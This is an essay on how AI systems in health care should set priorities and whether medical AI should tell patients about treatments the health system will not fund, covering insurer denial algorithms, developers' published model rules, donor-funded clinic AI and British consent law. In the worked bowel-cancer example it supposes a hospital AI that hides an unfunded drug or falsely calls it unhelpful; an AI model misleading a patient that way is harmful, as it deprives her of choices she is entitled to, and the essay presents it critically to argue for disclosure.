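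Several states have responded by requiring a human decision. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, allows only a physician or another qualified clinician to refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. An AI tool must also consider the patient's own history, not only data about groups. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas have passed related limits. These laws leave large gaps, because federal law governs Medicare, including its private plans, and shields many employers' health plans from state insurance rules.

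These laws also regulate who signs a refusal more than the grounds for it. According to Potter, internal documents show that UnitedHealth's subsidiary set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the program predicted, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a predicted 20-day stay, that is a margin of about five hours. A clinician under such a target could sign every refusal with little influence over any of them. The complaint against Cigna alleges that the company's doctors refused claims in batches, at about one per second. A better law would also require insurers to publish the targets, the reversal rates and any payment that depends on the outcome.

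In partial defense, insurers can fairly point out that a plan that approved everything would have to charge its members higher premiums, and that prior authorization can protect patients from procedures with real risks and little benefit. These points justify a published rule with a reason for each refusal, but not a hidden forecast of how long a 91-year-old should take to recover.

### What developers' rules leave open

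Developers have the weakest claim to set a country's priorities and possibly the widest reach. A company such as Anthropic or OpenAI answers to its board, investors, customers and the governments where it does business, and a patient in Kano can't vote for any of them. Both companies publish rules for their models, which outsiders can at least read and criticise.

In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic tells the model to treat a deployer's instructions much like those of a fairly trusted employer, and to follow unusual ones if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason. The deployer can narrow what Claude does but can't turn it against its users. Whatever the deployer says, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, so they can look elsewhere, and give basic safety information when a life is at risk. It shouldn't deceive users in ways that damage their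 interests, or help with illegal discrimination against them.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rank instructions in a chain of command, with the company's rules at the top, then the deployer's, then the user's. They tell models to obey applicable law and not to manipulate users. Under the fairness rule, a model should treat people differently only for relevant and lawful reasons.

These rules settle some cases. If an insurer told a model to say that an expensive drug doesn't work when it does, both documents would count against obeying. The rules help much less with an honest instruction to prefer the cheaper of two drugs. A ministry might give that instruction to pay for vaccines, and an insurer might give it to raise profits. Both have a business reason, so a test based on business reasons can't distinguish the ministry's public mandate from the insurer's pursuit of profit. The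 fairness rule also leaves open whether age is a relevant reason for choosing between two kidney patients, which is what people disagree about.

Neither document gives a threshold, a weight for severe illness, or a rule on whether a model should consider harm to other patients without being told to. The omission is defensible, because if OpenAI announced that a year of life was worth $50,000 everywhere, it would be claiming a power that no country had given it. But its models still have default priorities. The modest course would be to measure these priorities, publish them for each new version, and let health systems replace them.

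The developer can still make some decisions itself. It can refuse to build a ranking that puts migrants last, and it can require deployers to disclose when advice is based on an insurer's instructions.

### When the software is a gift

The division between developer, deployer and government is hardest to maintain when a foundation pays. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced Horizon1000, a $50 million programme to bring AI to 1,000 African primary care clinics and their surrounding communities by 2028, starting in Rwanda. That averages $50,000 per clinic, some of it in technology and support rather than cash. At Ethiopia's level of health spending, $27 per person a year, $50,000 would cover a year of care for about 1,850 people. A health ministry would find it hard to refuse such an offer or dispute its terms.

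The partners have said they will work with African governments, and a government that agrees can give the project a mandate that neither partner has alone. Working with a ministry could mean that the ministry approves each treatment rule, or that it approves a product whose rules the developer has already written. The foundation may shape priorities without changing any clinical rule, by choosing which clinics to include and which results to count. If it judges success by the number of pregnant women who get a full set of checks, the software will probably be good at prompting those checks, and older patients with high blood pressure may wait longer for the same nurse.

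A ministry can protect itself by keeping three powers in the contract. It should own the document that sets out which drugs come first, when to refer patients and what to do when a test is out of stock. It should be able to test each new version of the model before clinics use it, since an update made in California can change the advice in Rwanda without anyone editing a guideline. And it should keep the records in a form that another supplier could use, or it will lose its rules when the grant ends. Patients would still need a way to complain locally, since the foundation's head office is in Seattle.

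### WHO and citizens' panels

WHO is an obvious candidate for countries that don't want to depend on a company or a donor. It answers to its member states, but these no longer include the United States, which is home to several leading developers and left in January 2026. In its 2024 guidance on large AI models for health, WHO advises governments to have a regulator assess such models before use and independent auditors check them afterwards. It also asks developers to involve patients and clinicians from early in the design. These rules are about process, and WHO's record on tuberculosis in the 1990s is a good reason to keep them that way. WHO is better placed to judge which drugs cure a disease and how to test an AI fairly than to decide how much Peru should spend.

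Citizens' panels could supply the judgements about value. From 2002, NICE ran a Citizens Council of 30 members of the public, chosen to reflect the population. They heard from experts and debated questions that the evidence couldn't settle. The council concluded that the NHS shouldn't value people's health differently because of their age, and that age should matter only where it affects a treatment's benefits or risks. NICE adopted that principle, which is clearer and more defensible than European doctors' unannounced rationing by age.

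The council had less influence on the "rule of rescue", the impulse to save an identifiable person in immediate danger at almost any cost. In 2006 a majority wanted NICE to make room for it in exceptional cases. NICE declined, reasoning that the people who would then go without care matter just as much. That answer can be defended, but the problem remains that the body that convenes an advisory panel can overrule it. NICE did at least have to give its reasons in public.

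Inviting anyone to take part works less well than selecting participants. When Oregon was preparing its list of Medicaid services around 1990, about 1,000 people came to 47 community meetings. Health workers were heavily overrepresented, and few attendees were Medicaid patients, even though it was their care that the list would limit.

The format also affects whether people face the tradeoff at all. If asked separately about dialysis, cancer drugs and dental care, most people will say the state should pay for each. Marion Danis and Susan Goold designed an exercise called CHAT in which a group must agree on a health plan using a fixed number of markers, too few to cover every benefit on the board. Most participants in early American trials said they would accept their group's plan, even though it meant giving up some benefits. This is evidence that ordinary people can make such choices, but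 weaker evidence that they will accept the consequences, because it is easier to accept a plan after a game than to accept being refused care when ill.

A health ministry could put an AI's priorities to a panel chosen by lottery before clinics start using the system. The members could see what the model recommends for a few dozen patients under two or three different settings, and what everyone else would give up under each, then recommend a setting to the ministry. Choosing the panel by lottery would matter because patients' groups and manufacturers can campaign for a drug, but the people whose operations will be postponed to pay for it don't yet know who they are. A panel chosen this way is one of the few bodies likely to include some of them.

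## What medical AI should say about care the system does not fund

Suppose a health ministry asks a citizens' panel what its AI should prioritize, adopts the panel's advice and publishes the resulting priorities. A woman with cancer then asks the AI about her treatment, and the drug most likely to help her costs more than the ministry will pay. The AI shouldn't advise the public service to buy it. People who agree on that can still disagree about whether the AI should tell her the drug exists.

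Doctors and economists were debating whether rationing should be explicit or implicit long before AI. Explicit rationing limits care by published rules, while implicit rationing limits it through unannounced clinical judgement, delay or omission. A health system can do both at once. A ministry may publish its reasons for refusing to fund a drug, which meets Daniels and Sabin's publicity condition, while a patient who might benefit from the drug leaves her appointment believing that nothing better exists.

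### The case for leaving limits unspoken

The sociologist David Mechanic defended implicit rationing in 1995. He accepted explicit limits on budgets and on the spread of expensive technology, but wanted doctors and patients to work out the rest. He argued that people differ greatly in what they want from treatment, so any fixed rule will give it to some who hardly care and refuse it to others who want it badly. The people refused will protest, more angrily than they would about a waiting list, and governments tend to give way. A few British health districts, for example, had stopped paying for in vitro fertilisation and then relaxed the ban.

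Mechanic also doubted that explicit rules would bind the powerful. In 1961, while Mechanic was having lunch with the head of a pioneering dialysis unit in Seattle, word came that a senator wanted dialysis for a friend. A committee that included members of the public chose who got the unit's few places, but before lunch was over there was a plan to get round it by treating the friend as a research subject.

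The health economist Joanna Coast argued that openness about rationing can also do harm. A patient who learns that care was refused because of money has to cope with the refusal as well as the illness, and citizens who help to refuse care may find that painful too. The Office of Health Economics' *Our Certain Fate* reports that opponents of explicit rationing think vagueness may leave people more satisfied than harsh explicitness.

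In *Tragic Choices* (1978), the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt tried to explain why societies hide such decisions. A society that calls life priceless but buys too few dialysis machines contradicts itself whenever someone dies for lack of one. If officials quietly set the number of machines in a budget, the shortage seems unavoidable and the choice of patients seems purely medical. When the public sees through one method, the society moves to another. In 1962, a magazine revealed that the Seattle committee choosing dialysis patients considered candidates' jobs and churchgoing. Ten years later, Congress extended Medicare to nearly every American with kidney failure, which ended the need to choose among them, at great expense. Calabresi and Bobbitt thought concealment did harm because it sacrifices honesty to protect other values.

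These arguments are weaker for an AI that follows a ministry's list. Mechanic favored silence because it protects a doctor's discretion, but an AI that applies a published rule has little discretion. Mechanic also thought a doctor should tell the patient when an insurer's administrators refuse something the doctor believes would help, and the woman with cancer is in much the same position as that patient.

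### The case for telling the patient

The ethicist Len Doyal took the other side, arguing that explicit criteria are essential to "the moral management of health care". Patients who don't know about a limit can't plan around it, check that it applies equally to their neighbours, or hold anyone responsible for it.

Marcus (2007), in *Should you tell patients about beneficial treatments that they cannot have?*, describes a man going blind from macular degeneration. A new drug might save his sight, but the NHS won't pay for it. He might have relatives who would, or he could sell his car, which he can no longer drive. Marcus, a haematologist, accepts that the state may refuse to fund the drug, but thinks a doctor who keeps quiet about it betrays the patient. Firth (2007), on the other side of the same debate, argues that telling patients about unfunded drugs would harm them.

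Marcus's argument relies partly on what the man could do with the information. Lindberg, Broström and Johansson (2023), in *An Egalitarian Perspective on Information Sharing*, point out that if usefulness were the only reason to tell patients, doctors would inform those who can afford private care and leave poorer ones in ignorance. Lindberg and colleagues base the duty to inform on honesty between equals, which applies even if the patient can do nothing with the information. One of their examples is Bill, who needs dialysis and worries about managing it himself at home. His doctor persuades him that home dialysis is gentler and will preserve what remains of his kidney function. That is true, but the doctor's main reason for recommending it is that the hospital unit is short of places.

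They would make disclosure the default and ask doctors to justify leaving something out. Good reasons include an emergency elsewhere, a patient who can't take in any more information, or a risk of serious distress. They reject the worry that honesty will damage trust, because trust that depends on hiding the reasons is undeserved. Patients may also want to give up care willingly for others, which they can't do unless they know about it.

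In *The desirability of being open about health care rationing decisions*, Owen-Smith, Coast and Donovan interviewed 31 patients and 21 professionals about treatment for severe obesity and breast cancer. Nearly all the patients wanted to know how money affected their care. Some found the knowledge distressing, and one regretted being told. The sample is too small to show how common such regret is, but the main finding is notable because Coast had earlier argued against being open with patients about rationing.

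The professionals also favoured openness but often found it hard in practice. In *No decisions about us without us*, Russell, Greenhalgh and colleagues cite a survey in which almost a third of oncologists said they did not discuss unfunded drugs with their patients. They don't give its sample size, so the figure is only a rough guide. Surveys can also miss some rationing because, as de Ruijter and colleagues note, doctors can report only the rationing they are aware of. An AI trained to imitate doctors may likewise be unable to disclose which omissions were due to cost.

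Failing to mention a treatment does further damage when the doctor is wrong about its funding. A column in The Independent discusses a patient called Huggins, whose doctors had not mentioned proton treatment, a form of radiotherapy, and didn't know that the NHS had a scheme to provide it. Huggins's boyfriend thought they could hardly recommend something the NHS could not supply. But if the doctors had named the treatment and said they believed the NHS didn't cover it, the family could have checked.

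### Top-up payments in England

Until 2008, telling patients in England about a drug the NHS did not fund could lead them to lose the free care they already had. Government guidance allowed hospitals to classify patients who bought an extra cancer drug as private and charge them for the rest of their treatment too. Linda O'Boyle, who had bowel cancer, lost her free NHS treatment after buying cetuximab, and died in March 2008.

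Ministers asked Mike Richards, the national cancer director, to review the policy. In November, Richards recommended that patients who bought extra drugs should keep their NHS care, provided they paid the full cost of the private treatment and received it separately from that care. The government agreed. NICE also began to accept higher prices for some life-extending drugs for patients near the end of life, so that fewer people would have to pay for them themselves.

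Openness therefore changed the health system's priorities as well as its billing rules. The system gave extra weight to dying patients who could name the drug they wanted, while the people who would get less care to pay for it remained unknown. This is a good reason for an AI that mentions an unfunded drug to explain what else the money pays for.

Patients could also ask the NHS to make an exception for them. Russell and colleagues report about 26,000 of these individual funding requests a year in England. Most of the local bodies that decided them received 100 to 200 a year, and approval rates ranged from 0% to 100%, so a request was far more likely to succeed in some districts than in others. Some patients found attending the panels distressing. The title of one study of refused patients quotes the reaction "you just want to get the money and the drug".

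The NHS has since abolished those local bodies, but individual requests continue. AI could write them for patients who lack the time or education to do it themselves. If that raised the number tenfold, a panel that used to receive 100 to 200 requests a year would receive four to eight every working day. An AI that offers to write an appeal should therefore tell the patient when they have no grounds for one.

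### What Montgomery requires

British courts give patients a right to hear about some alternative treatments, but it is unclear whether that right covers a drug the NHS won't buy. Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes, which gave her a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her doctor didn't mention the risk, expecting her to ask for a caesarean if she knew about it. Her son was born with severe disabilities.

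The UK Supreme Court held in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and of "any reasonable alternative or variant treatments". A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant, or if the doctor should realise that this particular patient would. Guildhall Chambers' *Informed consent* (2026) sets out the same test.

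The judgment leaves unclear whether doctors must tell patients about treatments the NHS does not fund. The judges said a patient may choose among the "available" treatments, which might exclude a drug that no NHS hospital will buy. But they also recognised that officials' decisions about resources affect what doctors can offer, and that patients can challenge those decisions under public law. A patient who never hears of a decision can't challenge it, but the judges did not require doctors to mention such decisions.

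In *McCulloch* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors decide which alternative treatments are reasonable, provided a responsible body of medical opinion supports their choice. In the judges' example, a doctor who considers four of ten possible treatments reasonable must explain those four but needn't mention the other six. The judges treated "reasonable" as meaning clinically suitable. On that reading, the four should include a drug that the doctor thinks would work best and rejects only because of its price. However, the judges also approved an earlier Scottish judgment that referred to treatments that are both reasonable and available. The dispute was about common anti-inflammatory drugs, so it didn't test whether a doctor can leave out a treatment because of its price.

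Patients have a weak claim to hear about remote or experimental treatments. *Richard Booth QC wins Montgomery claim* (1 Crown Office Row, 2018) describes a woman with complications from a blood clot who sued because nobody had told her about an experimental treatment, which only a few European centres might have provided, and lost. The Royal College of Physicians and Surgeons of Glasgow likewise advises doctors that Montgomery doesn't oblige them to offer every treatment found anywhere in the world. Patients have a much stronger claim to hear about a licensed drug that a private clinic across town could give them next week.

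Some academic lawyers think the courts are mistaken, and *Back to the future* argues that the law on alternatives has "taken a wrong turn". Professional guidance has asked more of doctors than the courts clearly do. In 2008 the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, told them to inform patients of "any treatments that you believe have greater potential benefit" than those they could offer. The judgments are about doctors and other health professionals, so none of this settles what a chatbot's developer owes a patient.

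### Three answers to one patient

Suppose, with invented figures, that a 61-year-old woman has advanced bowel cancer. Patients who have chemotherapy live for 14 months on average. Adding a second drug gives them another four months, worth 0.25 QALYs, for €30,000. That is €120,000 per QALY in a country with a threshold of €50,000, so paying for her drug would displace 0.6 QALYs elsewhere. The national medicines committee refused it in March. She asks the hospital's AI what treatment she should have, and it could hide the limit:

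> Chemotherapy is the standard treatment for your cancer and usually slows it for several months. You can start next Tuesday.

Every word is true, as with Bill's dialysis, but she will probably conclude that nothing better exists. If she asks whether anything could be added, the AI could present the limit as a medical fact:

> Adding another drug to your chemotherapy would not help you.

This is false, and more harmful than silence because it discourages her from asking anyone else. "Not clinically indicated" would mislead her in the same way. If the sentence goes into her notes, it may mislead her next doctor as well. The description of resistant tuberculosis as "often untreatable" had the same fault. A third answer neither hides the limit nor disguises it:

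> Chemotherapy is the best treatment the public service will pay for, and you can start next Tuesday. Adding a second drug gives people with your cancer about four more months on average, although many get no benefit and it often causes a painful rash. In March the national medicines committee accepted that the drug works but decided not to fund it, because it judged that the money would do more for other patients. Your doctor can request an exception if your case is unusual, but most requests fail, so I'd advise against delaying chemotherapy while you wait. A private clinic would charge about €40,000, including infusions and tests. I can help you work out what that would mean for your family before you decide.

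The third answer is the best, but some patients will be worse off for hearing it. This patient may spend her last year thinking about four months she couldn't have. Her husband may feel he has to find the money even if she would rather he didn't. If they have €8,000 in savings and borrow the other €32,000 at 8% interest over ten years, they will repay about €390 a month. She can expect to live 18 months with the drug, so he could still be repaying the loan more than eight years after her death. An AI that mentions the private clinic without this calculation would serve her badly.

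Patients can choose to hear less. The Montgomery judges accepted that a doctor needn't discuss risks with a patient who makes it clear that she doesn't want to. But asking "Would you like to hear about a drug we don't fund?" reveals that there is one. The hospital should ask all patients early whether they want to hear about unfunded drugs, before anyone knows whether one exists for them, and let them change their minds later.

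The AI also can't usefully list everything that money could buy, because a clinic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, with a spending threshold of $87 per QALY, goes without most of what a Belgian hospital provides. The AI should name an option if it suits the patient and she has a realistic way to get it. Otherwise, one sentence saying that effective treatment exists but the clinic can't supply it is enough to keep her from thinking her disease is incurable.

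An AI can explain everyday limits on care briefly. Lindberg and colleagues describe David, who has had a headache for three weeks. His doctor tells him that it is nothing serious and that he doesn't need a scan, but actually thinks a scan costs too much for such a small chance of a tumour. An AI could instead tell David that a serious cause is very unlikely, that the health service doesn't scan everyone at such low risk, and which changes in his symptoms mean he should come back. He would then know that some risk remains, and might return sooner if the headache got worse.

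### When the patient asks a second AI

The case for not mentioning unfunded care depends on the patient not finding out about it. In 2015 the Montgomery judges already thought it wrong to treat patients as dependent on their doctors for information, because so many looked it up online. Now the woman with bowel cancer can photograph her treatment plan and ask another AI whether anything is missing.

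Let d be the distress of hearing about the drug from the hospital, D the distress of discovering later that the hospital kept quiet, and q the chance of discovering it. On average, silence spares patients distress only if

q × D < d

If finding out later about an unfunded drug is twice as distressing as being told at the start, silence does more harm than good once more than half of patients find out. Easy access to AI makes patients more likely to find out, and may make finding out more distressing if they learn of the drug too late to benefit. The patients who never find out will often be those without a phone, or without the confidence to question a hospital. Silence would spare them some distress but leave them with fewer choices than everyone else.

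The second AI may also be wrong. It may have no record that her kidneys are too weak for the drug, or it may quote an American price. If the hospital has already told her what the drug does, what it costs and why the committee refused it, she can check the second answer against that. If the hospital has said nothing, she may reasonably trust the AI that mentioned the drug, even when its advice is worse. A hospital that doesn't want its own AI to discuss private treatment should at least let the AI tell patients that it can't discuss it. That would be consistent with Anthropic's rule that Claude tell users what it can't help with.

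### When the listener is a clinician

The worry about distress mostly disappears when a doctor or nurse is asking. The AI should always show a clinician the better option and the reason the system won't pay for it, even if the patient has asked not to know. The clinician may know of a trial that would provide the drug free, or notice that the patient qualifies for an exception.

Leaving it out would also undermine the judgement that the *McCulloch* test relies on. The court let doctors cut ten possible treatments down to four because this takes professional skill. If an AI makes the cut first and shows only four, the doctor hasn't judged the other six. And if the AI removed one of them because of its price, the doctor may tell the patient in good faith that there was no medical reason to consider it.

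Clinicians need brevity, and a note such as "Drug B: about four months' extra survival; refused on cost, March 2026; exceptions possible" takes a few seconds to read. The doctor can decide with the patient how much of it to discuss, and should record what was said, because the patient may later ask the hospital's AI about the drug from home. If only the doctor or only the AI mentions the drug, she will have good reason to wonder what else they haven't told her.
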